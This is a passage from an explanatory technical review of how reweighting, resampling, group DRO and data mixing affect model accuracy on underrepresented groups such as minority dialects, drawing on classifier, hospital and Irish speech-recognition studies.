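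Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, analyse the same kind of data with a model that has one constant for everyone, so the constant must fall between the two groups' right answers. Suppose those answers are 1 apart and the loss is the squared error. At natural shares, the constant falls a tenth of the way from the standard variety's answer to the dialect's. This adds 0.81 to the dialect's loss and 0.01 to the standard variety's, for an average of 0.09. Equal weights put the constant halfway, which adds 0.25 to both. The average added loss nearly triples, and more data can't reduce it.

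Language models are probably closer to the first case for most text. Elle found that their hidden states nearly always reveal which variety a question is in, so the models have that information available to use. Short or neutral inputs are harder. To many South Africans, "I'll do it just now" means later, while an outsider would expect it at once. If nothing else in the message indicates the speaker's variety, the model has to favour one reading, and the training mix will influence which.

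Limited capacity can force a compromise even when the groups are easy to tell apart, because the model may be unable to fit a separate set of rules for each. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study a single linear model that must serve two groups. If the same coefficients are best for both groups, there is no trade-off. If the best coefficients differ, changing the weights can improve the model for one group only by making it worse for the other. The limit is sometimes legal, and they note that lawyers commonly read the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act as ruling out separate lending models for different groups.

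Reweighting can't close every gap. Suppose the dialect questions are inherently noisier, and even the best model for the dialect does worse on it than on the standard variety. Giving the dialect all the weight would produce that model and leave a gap. Narrowing it further would require making both groups' errors larger. Fallah and colleagues show that, in their model, such a gap can't occur when the two groups are equally noisy, but it can when the difference in noise is large compared with the difference between the groups' best models.

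They also distinguish between how much data to collect from a group and how much its errors should count, two decisions that are easy to confuse. A developer could collect 5,000 texts in each variety and still weight the loss by prevalence. The dialect would then make up half the data but have a tenth of the influence on the objective.

Their rule for the best sample also differs from the one above. It sets a group's sample in proportion to the weight on its errors times the noise in its outcomes, adjusted for how varied its inputs are. If the groups are alike in noise and inputs, a dialect with a weight of 10% should get 10% of the sample. The formula of Rolf and colleagues gives it 25% when p = 1, the rate at which errors fall in this linear model.

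The disagreement comes from who is affected by a poor estimate of what the dialect needs. In the scaling model, the error affects only dialect users, who make up a tenth of the average. In a forced compromise, the dialect's data shifts the shared answer by only a tenth as much, so imprecise dialect data does less damage. Whether oversampling helps the average therefore depends partly on how far the model can learn the dialect separately. The case for collecting extra dialect text is stronger when the model can do this more fully.

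That rule assumes the developer already knows how each group's inputs vary, perhaps from plenty of unlabelled text. Without that knowledge, training can produce the wrong compromise between the groups, and the resulting error grows as the groups differ more. Fallah and colleagues find that the best sample is then closer to an equal split, even if one group's errors are weighted much more heavily. Their allocation rules minimise an upper limit on the error rather than the error itself, and they assume that a text costs the same to collect in either group.

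A small mistake in a compromise model can also shift errors from one group to the other with little effect on the average. Near the best compromise, one group's gain and the other's loss nearly cancel when each is multiplied by that group's weight. A developer needs each group's score to notice the shift.

### Why the textbook weight can be wrong

The textbook weight, target share divided by allocation, is the best choice with unlimited data. With a limited sample, Holstege and colleagues show that it usually puts too much on the small group. In their one-constant model, the compromise error is lowest when the dialect counts for its target share, and the noise is lowest when it counts for its natural share. The best setting lies between the two:

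best share = (target share + η × natural share) / (1 + η)

The quantity η is large when the data are noisy, the model has many coefficients, the sample is small, or the groups hardly differ. When the groups hardly differ, weighting still adds as much noise as usual but corrects only a small problem.

One example is a model with 100 coefficients, a natural dialect share of 10% and a target share of 50%, where the groups differ by one standard deviation of the noise. With 10,000 examples, the dialect should count for 46% of the loss, so each dialect text should get 7.7 times the weight of a standard text, rather than the 9 times that would match the target. With 1,000 examples, the dialect should count for 29% of the loss, and each dialect text should get 3.7 times the weight. If the groups differ by half as much, the best share with 10,000 examples falls to 38%.

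Developers rarely know these quantities, so Holstege and colleagues choose the weights by testing them on held-out data. Across five weighting methods and three datasets, the improvement over the standard weights was statistically significant at the lenient 10% level in 12 of 15 cases.

Kimura and Hino describe a simpler way to make the weights less extreme, which is to divide the target share by a blend of the target share and the allocation. An even blend lowers the dialect's weight from 5 to 1.7 and raises the standard variety's from 0.56 to 0.71. Like the smaller powers that Shimodaira recommended, this reduces noise but adds some bias.

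Stromberg and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that the small group needs more than the textbook weight, because they have a different goal. Holstege and colleagues minimise an average over the target population. Stromberg and colleagues minimise the error of whichever class does worse, which usually means making the two error rates equal. For a class that makes up 10% of the data, their best relative weight is:

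9 + 8 × r / (0.2 − r), where r is the number of features divided by the number of examples

With 100 features, the weight on the rare class that makes the error rates equal is 9.4 for 10,000 examples and 17 for 1,000. For 500 examples or fewer, the rare class has a higher error rate at any weight.

This is probably because a model with many features can partly memorise the rare examples. Once it fits them closely, their losses are small, so even a large weight does little to change how the model treats new examples. Stromberg and colleagues cite earlier work in which the weights had no effect on the final model when it could fit every training example perfectly.

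In theory, a developer with little dialect text gets the best balanced average from a weight below the textbook value and the best worst-group result from a weight above it. Neither formula gives a number to use for a language model, because both come from linear models with a known number of features. Even when they retrained only the last layer of image classifiers, Stromberg and colleagues had to estimate how many features mattered (two or three). A developer can instead try several weights on held-out dialect text, but this requires enough of that text. When Holstege and colleagues cut one of their datasets to 5% of its original size, tuned weights helped less, probably because too few examples were left to tune them on.

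## What happened when reweighting was tried on classifiers?

In experiments on classifiers, which are models that pick an answer from a fixed list, reweighting has raised worst-group accuracy by as much as 35 points. In other experiments it made no difference, and in one it lowered both worst-group and average accuracy. The result depended largely on whether the model had already fitted every training example and on why it did badly on the small group. Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used networks far smaller than current language models. But they compare the methods under controlled conditions, which developers can rarely afford to do in large training runs.

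### The mix mattered more than the weights

Rolf and colleagues tested their predictions on five datasets: photos of animals and vehicles, photos of skin lesions, book reviews, records from online courses, and census records. They split each dataset into two groups, such as older and younger patients, or reviews of history and fantasy books. They then kept the training set the same size and varied its mix from all one group to all the other.

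As the theory predicts, average loss had a flat optimum. It barely changed across the middle of the range, while the losses of individual groups often changed considerably. With the animal and vehicle photos, average loss rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set, even though their prevalence was just 10%. With the skin photos, it rose sharply when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20%.

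They also weighted or resampled each mix to match the groups' prevalence. On the two sets of photos, this helped most when one group was almost absent from training, and helped less as the mix improved. It had little effect on the course and census models, which were random forests (collections of decision trees that vote on the answer). On the book reviews, where the model was a linear classifier, weighting increased the loss.

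One possible reason is that weighting had little to correct in these last three datasets. When Rolf and colleagues fitted their scaling formula to them, the total amount of data seemed to matter more than the amount from each group. Weighting would then add its usual noise with little benefit.

In a further test, the model could do worse on groups with few training examples when it received each example's group as an input. Rolf and colleagues think this is because it had too few examples to learn anything specific to those groups.

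They also used the scaling formula to plan a larger collection of book reviews. They fitted it to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each genre, then chose the mix with the lowest predicted loss for the worse-off genre. On average, this mix did better for that genre than natural or equal shares, without increasing the average loss. But the recommendations were very unstable. Across ten pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost zero to 14% for a collection of 20,000 reviews, and from almost zero to 82% for one of 40,000. A developer with only 1,000 dialect texts would have an even smaller sample to fit the formula to.

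A little minority data may even help the majority. In *MIME*, Chari, Ba and colleagues replaced some of the majority's training examples with minority ones and measured accuracy on the majority alone. Accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.9 points on average in five datasets, then fell when they replaced too many examples. They define the minority as the group on which models do worse, and they attribute the gain to its having more examples near the boundary between two answers, which are the most useful for placing that boundary. The benefit disappeared when the groups had little in common. For example, adding human faces to the training data of a model that told male chickens from female ones lowered its accuracy on chickens.

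These gains may be overstated. Chari and colleagues counted a trial as a success if any of the mixed training sets beat the one without minority data, and with several mixes, at least one would often do so by chance alone. The experiments are better evidence that a modest amount of related minority data does little harm to the majority.

### Why weights fade

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect.

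The final networks also mostly agreed about individual images. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that had the same weighting but different random starting points. The comparison favors the first figure, because each weighting's label was a majority vote of nine networks, but changing the weighting clearly didn't produce very different models.

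A network that gets every training example right can still reduce its loss by becoming more confident. Its loss on an example is then roughly e^(−scale × margin). The margin is how far the example lies on the correct side of the boundary between answers, and the scale grows with the magnitude of the network's parameters.

Suppose a dialect example has nine times the weight of a standard one. Since 9 is about e^2.2, the weight has the same effect as subtracting 2.2 from scale × margin. The two losses are then equal when the dialect example's margin is larger by 2.2 divided by the scale, which is 0.22 at a scale of 10 and 0.022 at a scale of 100. The scale keeps growing during training, so this extra margin shrinks towards zero.

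Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, studied linear classifiers whose training examples can all be separated correctly by a straight boundary. They proved that training approaches the boundary with the widest gap to the nearest examples, whatever the weights. The weights affect only how quickly it gets there. The remaining distance shrinks roughly as one over the logarithm of the number of steps, so squaring the number of steps only about halves it.

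So weights can still matter if training stops early. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, to classify whether two sentences meant the same thing. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs it classified as paraphrases took more than 100 passes over the training data to settle, while developers usually fine-tuned BERT for three or four.

L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, also restores some of the effect by limiting the scale. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, doesn't limit the scale and didn't restore the effect. Byrd and Lipton object that relying on a penalty makes the weights hard to interpret. A developer who sets a weight of nine has no principled way to choose the penalty that would give that weight its intended effect.

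*Importance Tempering* (Lu, Izzo and colleagues, 2022) changes the margins directly. It multiplies the network's score by a number set for each group before computing the loss, instead of multiplying the loss afterwards. If that number is 1/3 for the dialect and 1 for the standard variety, a dialect example needs three times the margin to reach the same loss. This holds however large the scores get, so the effect doesn't fade.

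When the groups are the classes being predicted, such as rare and common types of object, their theory recommends numbers proportional to the square root of each group's size. Group sizes of 1,000 and 9,000 give the factor of 1/3 above. They tested this on a ten-class photo dataset after cutting five classes to a hundredth the size of the others. Accuracy on the worst class was 21.5% with ordinary training, 33.2% with weighting and 57.2% with different margins. Average accuracy rose from 67.5% to 76.7% with different margins, partly because the test set had equal numbers from every class. When each group includes examples from several classes, as dialects usually do, group sizes alone don't determine the best setting, so a developer has to tune it.

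### How group DRO works

Inverse-proportion sampling sets its weights from the sizes of the groups. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, sets them from the losses, and changes them throughout training to reduce the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced a stable way of doing this. In simplified form:

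1. Give each group the same weight.
2. Measure each group's current loss.
3. Multiply each group's weight by e^(step size × loss), then rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Adjust the model, with each group's loss multiplied by its weight.
5. Go back to the second step.

Suppose the loss is 0.9 on the dialect and 0.4 on the standard variety, and the step size is 0.1. One update raises the dialect's weight from 50% to 51.2%. If the losses stayed the same, the weight would reach 73% after 20 updates. If the dialect's loss fell below the standard variety's, its weight would fall. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier version, which put all the weight on the worst group at each step, could be unstable. The gradual version adds less than 5% to training time.

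Group DRO gives extra weight to groups that are hard to learn, whatever their size, so a small group that is easy to learn gets little. For some simple models, a fixed set of weights would give the same result, but finding those weights is as hard as running group DRO. For neural networks, there may be no fixed weights that do this.

Group DRO has the same weakness as ordinary weights when a network fits all its training data. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. The rarest group was blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 photos. With the usual settings, ordinary training and group DRO both reached almost 100% accuracy on every group's training photos, but only 41.1% on the worst group's test photos. Group DRO gives more weight to the group with the highest training loss, which makes little difference when every group's loss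 is close to zero.

Stopping early raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy on these photos to 88.3%, but lowered ordinary training's from 41.1% to 25.0%. A network that can't fit every example will get some wrong, and ordinary training does little to keep those errors from falling on a rare group. Regularisation therefore helped the small group only when the training method also protected it.

Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photos, this gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest, even with a strong L2 penalty. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term to each group's loss, equal to a constant divided by the square root of the group's size. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Making the constant too large hurt the large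 groups.

### Oversampling, discarding and group DRO compared

Sagawa and colleagues then compared ordinary training, inverse-proportion sampling and group DRO, trying several penalties and stopping points for each. Besides CelebA, they used Waterbirds and MultiNLI. In Waterbirds, water birds usually appear over water and land birds over land. MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs in which words like "never" often signal a contradiction. In all three datasets, the worst-served groups are those for which the usual clue is misleading, such as water birds on land.

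| Dataset | Ordinary training: average / worst group (%) | Inverse-proportion sampling: average / worst group (%) | Group DRO: average / worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

On the photos, both methods raised accuracy in the worst group by 24 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 2 to 4 points. On the sentence pairs, inverse-proportion sampling lowered both worst-group and average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that it overemphasised the rarest group to the detriment of the others. Group DRO avoided this, presumably because it could reduce that group's weight once its loss had fallen.

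*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) added a method, discarding data until every group was as small as the smallest, and a dataset, CivilComments. In CivilComments, a model must label online comments as toxic or not, and the groups are based partly on whether a comment mentions an identity such as a race or religion. They tried 50 combinations of training settings for each method and dataset. Their comparison covers only worst-group accuracy, so any loss in average accuracy from discarding data is unknown.

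| Dataset | Data left after discarding | Ordinary training (worst group, %) | Inverse-proportion sampling (worst group, %) | Discarding (worst group, %) | Group DRO (worst group, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5% | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | 3% | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| MultiNLI | 4% | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments | 19% | 61.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 69.9 |

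Ordinary training did far better here than in the earlier comparison, reaching 85.5% instead of 63.7% on Waterbirds and 79.7% instead of 47.8% on CelebA. This is most likely because the search over training settings was wider. The result suggests that careful tuning could have provided some of the benefit once credited to reweighting, as long as the developer chose settings by their worst-group accuracy. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead, every method's worst-group accuracy dropped by at least 10 points.

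The three methods that balance or protect groups performed about equally well except on MultiNLI, where group DRO beat the other two by more than eight points. Idrissi and colleagues point out that few of MultiNLI's sentence pairs contain a negation word, so the misleading clue is a minor part of the task. Balancing the groups removes the clue but also loses much of what a model could learn from the other pairs.

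Surprisingly, discarding 95% of the data worked, even though it left only 224 photos in Waterbirds. The image networks had already learned from a much larger collection of images, and BERT from books and Wikipedia, so they needed the remaining examples only to learn the final task.

Discarding examples also depended less on early stopping and penalties. With only weak regularisation, its average score across the four datasets fell by 1.5 points, compared with 12 for inverse-proportion sampling and 10.3 for group DRO. Removing examples changes which ones lie nearest the boundary, so the effect doesn't fade as the scale grows. Byrd and Lipton saw the same contrast. When they removed some of the cat or dog images, the network's predictions shifted towards the larger class, and compensating weights did not shift them back.

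*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data from the larger group can reduce the worst group's error when the data contain enough extreme examples. A larger sample usually contains more outliers. If the few examples nearest a classifier's boundary determine its position, the large group's outliers can push the boundary into the region where the small group's examples lie. Cutting the large group down removes many of those outliers.

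Oversampling with early stopping can amount to discarding majority examples. Idrissi and colleagues estimate that their best inverse-proportion run on CelebA had seen only 44% of the majority's photos when it stopped. Discarding is risky without group labels, however, because random cuts can remove many of a rare group's few examples. When the team discarded examples to balance only the answers, such as blond and not blond, worst-group accuracy averaged 69.6%, below the 73.5% from ordinary training.

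### Separate models for different patients

In *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* (2022), Afrose, Song and colleagues studied groups that are more like dialect speakers, because they are defined by who a person is rather than by a misleading clue. When predicting which hospital patients would die, a standard network correctly predicted 61% of deaths overall but only 50% among Black patients, who made up 9.6% of the data.

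They tried eight common ways of balancing rare and common outcomes across the whole population, and the results varied by group. Randomly discarding survivors from the hospital data gave better results for Asian patients but slightly worse ones for Black patients and those aged 90 or over. In a lung cancer task, where surviving five years was the rare outcome, a model trained after discarding data more selectively identified 63% to 100% of survivors in each age group. But in the worst-affected age group, only 3% of the patients it predicted would survive actually did.

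Their alternative was to train a separate model for each underserved group. For the Black patients' model, they kept everyone's records, added as many as 19 copies of the records of Black patients who died, and chose the number of copies that worked best. In the hospital task, this raised the share of deaths that the model caught by 6% to 38% in the four groups they highlight. In a breast cancer task, the share of deaths caught among Asian patients rose from 62% to 78%. Giving those patients' records more weight instead of copying them worked about as well. Giving more weight to every patient who died barely changed the result for Asian patients.

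A model that predicts death more often will catch more deaths even if it has learned nothing new. This doesn't fully explain the gains, because a measure that gives equal importance to survivors and deaths also improved for most of the highlighted groups. In one task, that measure fell for patients under 30 because the model wrongly predicted death for more survivors.

In 16 of 24 comparisons, the model made for a group worked best for that group. Using another group's model could be worse than using the original. For example, the breast cancer model for Black patients predicted only 55% of deaths among Asian patients. Models trained only on one group's records also did worse than the original on almost every measure, because there were too few records.

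For language models, the closest equivalent would be to train one model on everything and then fine-tune a version for each dialect. The hospital results favour this over training a dialect model from scratch, but they also show the downside of sending someone to the wrong version.

### Which results should carry over to language models

Reweighting should keep more of its effect in pretraining than in long fine-tuning runs. A model trained repeatedly on a few thousand texts may fit them completely, after which changing the example weights does little. In pretraining, the model trains on most texts only once, and the same opening words can continue in many ways, so the loss can't reach zero. Xu and colleagues found that when a linear classifier can't separate all its examples, the example weights go on shaping the solution however long training lasts. Predicting text is much more complex,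 but the same reasoning should apply. The trade-off between groups would then persist along with the benefit. A small dialect collection repeated many times could be an exception, because the model might memorise it while still learning from everything else.

Fine-tuning sometimes ends before the weights stop affecting the model. BERT was usually fine-tuned for three or four passes through the data, far fewer than the 100 it took for extreme weights to lose their influence. A developer can check whether the weight still matters by fine-tuning with two very different dialect weights and comparing the results on new dialect text. If the results are the same, changing the mix of examples is a better option than raising the weight further.

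Discarding most of the standard text looks reasonable only in fine-tuning. The classifiers that succeeded with 5% of the data were already pretrained, whereas a language model in pretraining has had no earlier training.

The gains of 24 to 41 points probably won't carry over to minority dialects. They came from tasks where a clue such as the background of a photo pointed to the wrong answer for the small group. Most of the gap between African American English and the standard variety seems to have other causes, and on recent reasoning tests it is only three or four points. Larger models may also have less to gain. When Lu and colleagues used a larger version of BERT, worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI under ordinary training rose from 65.7% to 74.0%, and group DRO's lead shrank from 12 points to 2.9. Reweighting is more promising for tasks such as labelling sentiment, where a model may treat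 the dialect itself as a sign of hostility. Fine-tuning on dialect examples with a balanced range of sentiments could weaken that association.

Group DRO has another problem with text prediction. The classifiers could reach almost zero training loss on every group, but dialect text with variable spelling could have a higher loss even under the best possible model. With a step size of 0.1, a permanent gap of 0.5 in loss would push the dialect's weight above 99% within 100 updates. Training would then give the standard variety almost no weight until its loss had risen to match the dialect's. A developer could reduce this risk by measuring how far each group's loss is above the lowest level that seems achievable for it, but estimating that level for a dialect takes a reasonable amount of genuine dialect text.

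## When does more data from a group help that group?

Increasing a group's share of the training data greatly improves accuracy for some groups and does nothing for others. A group's rarity in earlier training poorly predicts whether it will benefit, and the model's current accuracy on that group predicts this only roughly. Developers can often find out by fine-tuning a few models on different amounts of the data they already have.

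### Shares from 0% to 100%

Alloula, Jones and colleagues tested this in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter*, using handwritten digits, chest X-rays, photos of skin lesions and online comments. They split each dataset into two groups in several ways, such as into older and younger patients. For each split, they made 11 fine-tuning sets of the same size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy.

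On the three real-world datasets (all but the digits), the slopes of these lines ranged from 0 to 0.14. A slope of 0.14 means accuracy on a group rises by 14 percentage points as its share goes from 0% to 100%. The table averages the two groups in each pair.

| Groups | Gain when fine-tuning the whole network (points) | Gain when retraining only the last layer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Skin photos, by source of the photo | 12.9 | 2.0 |
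| Comments that do or don't mention sexual orientation | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Comments that do or don't mention race | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Chest X-rays, front or side view | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays, by patient's age | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Chest X-rays, by patient's gender | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays, white or non-white patients | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Skin photos, random halves | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Comments, random halves | 0.8 | −0.1 |

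The random halves differ only by chance, so a gain of about a point on the skin photos and comments is weak evidence of a real effect. Shares also mattered far less when the researchers retrained only the last layer, which limits how much a network can learn about one group specifically.

They then checked three common explanations for which groups gain. One of these, rarity in earlier training, didn't significantly predict gains in any of the three datasets. For example, X-rays showing medical support devices made up less than a fifth of the earlier data, but the model's loss on them didn't fall as their share rose.

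Poor starting accuracy predicted gains somewhat better. It correlated with larger gains on the X-rays and, very strongly, on the comments, but not on the skin photos. Class imbalance, where one answer is much more common than the other, predicted gains only on the comments. Alloula and colleagues conclude that none of the three explanations is reliable. That is fair, but the comments are the only text they tested, so starting accuracy may still help developers working with language predict gains.

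### The latent separation hypothesis

Their own explanation, the latent separation hypothesis, is that a group's share of the training data matters when the model's hidden states (its latent representations of inputs) differ between the groups. If toxic comments from two groups produce similar hidden states, and harmless comments from the two groups do too, a rule learned from one group will work for the other.

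In the digit example, the task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and half the digits were red and half green. A network fine-tuned without green digits did about as well on them as one fine-tuned only on green digits. But leaving high digits out of fine-tuning sharply lowered accuracy on them. The representations of high and low digits were about twice as far apart as those of red and green ones.

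Alloula and colleagues also prove a theorem. They measure separation by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two groups' chances of falling in any one region of the representation. It is 0 when the groups are distributed identically and 1 when they don't overlap. Suppose the distance is at most ε among test examples with the same right answer, and a developer trains two classifiers on data that differ only in the groups' shares. Then, ignoring plus and minus signs:

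change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

Whatever a classifier's decision boundary, its accuracy on the group is within ε of its overall accuracy. Because this holds for both classifiers, the change in group accuracy can differ from the change in overall accuracy by at most 2ε. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy changes by half a point, accuracy on the group can change by at most 4.5 points.

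The theorem covers classifiers with two possible answers and a fixed representation, so only the last layer is retrained. Fine-tuning a language model usually breaks both conditions, because the model chooses among many thousands of tokens and its representations change during training.

The theorem also guarantees low sensitivity to shares only when separation is small. When separation is wide, sensitivity may be high or low. For example, a model could record a writer's dialect in some of its numbers and the subject in others, and a classifier that sorts texts by subject could then ignore the dialect entirely.

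This matters for dialects because they are easy to identify from a language model's hidden states. For two equally common groups, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of (1 + distance) / 2, so the 99% accuracy of Elle's classifier implies a distance of at least 0.98. The theorem would then allow a change of 196 points, so it does not rule out any possible change. If dialects are easy to tell apart inside a model, changing their shares of the data may therefore affect the model's performance on them, but it need not. This inference combines two separate pieces of research, neither of which trained models on different dialect shares.

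Outside the theorem's conditions, the evidence for the hypothesis is mostly correlational. When Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks or trained them from scratch, correlations between separation and sensitivity ranged from 0.33 to 0.93, though each dataset provided only about five to ten pairs of groups. The hypothesis was also useful for predicting how balancing the data would affect two large, ready-made X-ray models. Balancing by type of view, where separation was wide, raised accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect.

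When one experiment directly reduced the separation by about 13%, the average gain from a larger share of the data fell from 1 point to zero. But overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%, so the model may have lost information that it needed for every group.

To measure separation, the researchers compared the groups on each number in the representation separately and averaged the results. This average can't exceed the full distance in the theorem and may be far below it. A low score therefore suggests that shares won't matter much, but doesn't guarantee it as a low full distance would.

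### Equal hours of Irish, unequal errors

Speech recognition research tests this more directly on dialects. Irish has three main dialects, Ulster, Connacht and Munster, and no spoken standard. In *Towards dialect-inclusive recognition in a low-resource language*, Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the same pretrained model on 12 mixtures of these dialects. The small training set had 16 hours of read speech from each dialect plus 5 hours from non-native speakers. The large set added 30 hours per dialect, mostly broadcast conversation. The table gives word error rates on a test set balanced by dialect and gender.

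| Training data | Total hours | Ulster (% errors) | Connacht (% errors) | Munster (% errors) | All speakers (% errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small set, equal hours | 53.5 | 37.4 | 32.5 | 30.7 | 33.8 |
| Small set + 30 hours of Ulster | 83.5 | 31.0 | 28.6 | 25.8 | 28.5 |
| Small set + 30 hours of Connacht | 83.5 | 34.9 | 28.8 | 26.3 | 30.4 |
| Small set + 30 hours of Munster | 83.5 | 34.5 | 28.2 | 23.6 | 29.1 |
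| Small set cut to 11 hours per dialect | 37.5 | 39.7 | 34.2 | 34.1 | 36.4 |
| Small set without Ulster | 37.9 | 52.7 | 36.0 | 33.0 | 41.7 |
| Small set without Connacht | 36.7 | 40.5 | 39.1 | 34.7 | 38.0 |
| Small set without Munster | 37.2 | 40.5 | 38.1 | 46.2 | 42.2 |
| Large set, equal hours | 143.5 | 26.3 | 23.7 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| Large set without Ulster | 97.9 | 46.1 | 28.0 | 22.8 | 33.5 |
| Large set without Connacht | 96.7 | 29.4 | 30.5 | 24.3 | 27.7 |
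| Large set without Munster | 97.2 | 29.2 | 29.2 | 35.8 | 31.7 |

Increasing the data for each dialect from 16 to 46 hours lowered every error rate by 9 to 11 points but only narrowed the gap between Ulster and Munster from 6.7 points to 6.3. Ulster speakers still had the highest error rate even when Ulster had 46 hours and the other dialects had 16 each. Equalizing the error rates would have required more than about three times as much data for Ulster as for each other dialect, if any ratio would have worked.

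The extra speech from Ulster, the worst-served group, cut errors for all three groups, by 6.4 points for Ulster, 3.9 for Connacht and 4.9 for Munster. Of the three additions, it also improved the average most. One reason the other groups did not lose accuracy is that the new hours were added to the existing speech without replacing any of it. The new hours also included a conversational style that the small set lacked, which probably helped with every dialect.

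### Transfer that works better one way

The sets of about 37 hours show more clearly what each dialect contributes, because their totals are nearly equal. When the training data left out the speakers' own dialect, the error rate rose by 13.0 points for Ulster speakers and 12.1 for Munster speakers, but by only 4.9 for Connacht speakers. Removing Munster speech raised Connacht speakers' error rate by almost as much, 3.9 points, even though the set without it had five more hours of Connacht speech. Munster speakers' error rate rose by just 0.6 points when Connacht speech was removed.

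Munster speech was therefore a fairly good substitute for Connacht speech, but the reverse substitution worked poorly. The large sets show the same pattern. Connacht speakers lost 5.5 points without Munster speech, not much less than the 6.8 they lost without their own. Munster speakers lost 4.3 points without Connacht speech and 15.8 without their own. Lonergan and colleagues trained only one system on each mixture, so differences of a point or less may be chance, but these losses are much larger.

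The scaling formula of Rolf and colleagues doesn't account for this, because it treats data from all other groups as interchangeable. In Irish, an hour of Munster speech benefits two dialects, so it makes sense to collect more of it than Munster speakers alone would need. Lonergan and colleagues plan to collect Ulster speech first, and suggest favouring Munster after that. They had thought Connacht, which lies geographically between the other two, might help most overall, but it helped least.

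Latent separation explains part of this. The classifier in *Towards spoken dialect identification of Irish* (Lonergan, Qian and colleagues, 2023) recognised Ulster speech 94% of the time but often confused Connacht with Munster. *Computational dialectology in Irish Gaelic* also gives Ulster a special status among the three, and cites a report that speakers of other dialects often switch off radio broadcasts in Ulster Irish. Ulster fits the hypothesis because it is easy to tell apart and depends heavily on its own data. Munster fits less well because it is easy to confuse with Connacht but still needs its own data. Distance alone also can't explain why transfer between two dialects works better in one direction, since the distance is the same both ways.

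Ulster is not always the worst-served dialect. In *Low-resource speech recognition and dialect identification of Irish in a multi-task framework*, Lonergan, Qian and colleagues (2024) trained a different model on 290 hours of speech and used a new test set. The error rates were 17.0% for Connacht, 15.5% for Ulster and 14.5% for Munster. The Ulster recordings used a smaller range of sentences, which may have made that part of the test easier.

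Similar amounts of new data can also bring different gains. In *Fotheidil*, Lonergan, Saratxaga and colleagues (2025) added 3,230 hours of radio to 398 hours of transcribed speech, using an earlier version of their recogniser to transcribe the radio. About 1,000 hours came from a mainly Ulster programme and almost as many from a mainly Munster one. The error rate fell from 18.5% to 15.3% for Ulster but only from 10.8% to 10.2% for Munster. Ulster had the fewest transcribed hours of the three dialects, so its speakers probably had the most to gain. The result is encouraging for other dialects with many recordings but few transcripts.

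When a dialect has very little data, reweighting the data may not help. *Pronunciation-Supervised Text-to-Speech for Irish (Gaeilge)* (2026) describes a synthetic voice trained on 12,311 clips, of which 8,451 leaned towards Munster pronunciation and only 229 towards Ulster. Training further on the Ulster clips made the voice worse without making it sound more like Ulster Irish.

Dropping other groups' data can also hurt the group. In *PAREDA* (2026), a very small speech recogniser tuned only on Indian accents got 12.6% of words wrong on Indian speakers, compared with 11.9% when tuned on all accents. If a developer needs data from other groups, other nonstandard speech may be the best source. In tests on Indic languages, *Dialect Matters* (2026) found that accuracy on new dialects was better predicted by whether the training speech was dialectal than by how closely the languages were related.

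### A pilot test before collecting data

A developer with 1,000 dialect texts could set aside 400 for testing and use the other 600 to find out whether more would help:

1. Fine-tune the model on a fixed set of standard texts.
2. Do the same with 150, 300 and 600 dialect texts added.
3. Do it again with 150, 300 and 600 extra standard texts added instead.
4. Repeat everything three times with different random selections of texts.
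5. Compare accuracy on the test texts in both varieties.

This takes 21 short training runs. If adding dialect texts raises dialect accuracy no more than adding the same number of standard texts, a shortage of dialect data probably isn't the main problem. Without the added standard texts for comparison, the developer could mistake the benefit of more data of any kind for the benefit of dialect data.

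*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) also roughly forecasts what more data would do, by fitting a curve to each group's error on samples of increasing size and extending it. The curve is a power law, so each time the data doubles, the error falls by a fixed fraction of the previous drop. Suppose dialect error is 40% with 150 texts, 35% with 300 and 32% with 600. The drops are 5 points and then 3, so the next should be 1.8, giving an error of 30.2% with 1,200 texts. All the drops after 600 texts add up to 4.5 points, so the error would level off at 27.5%.

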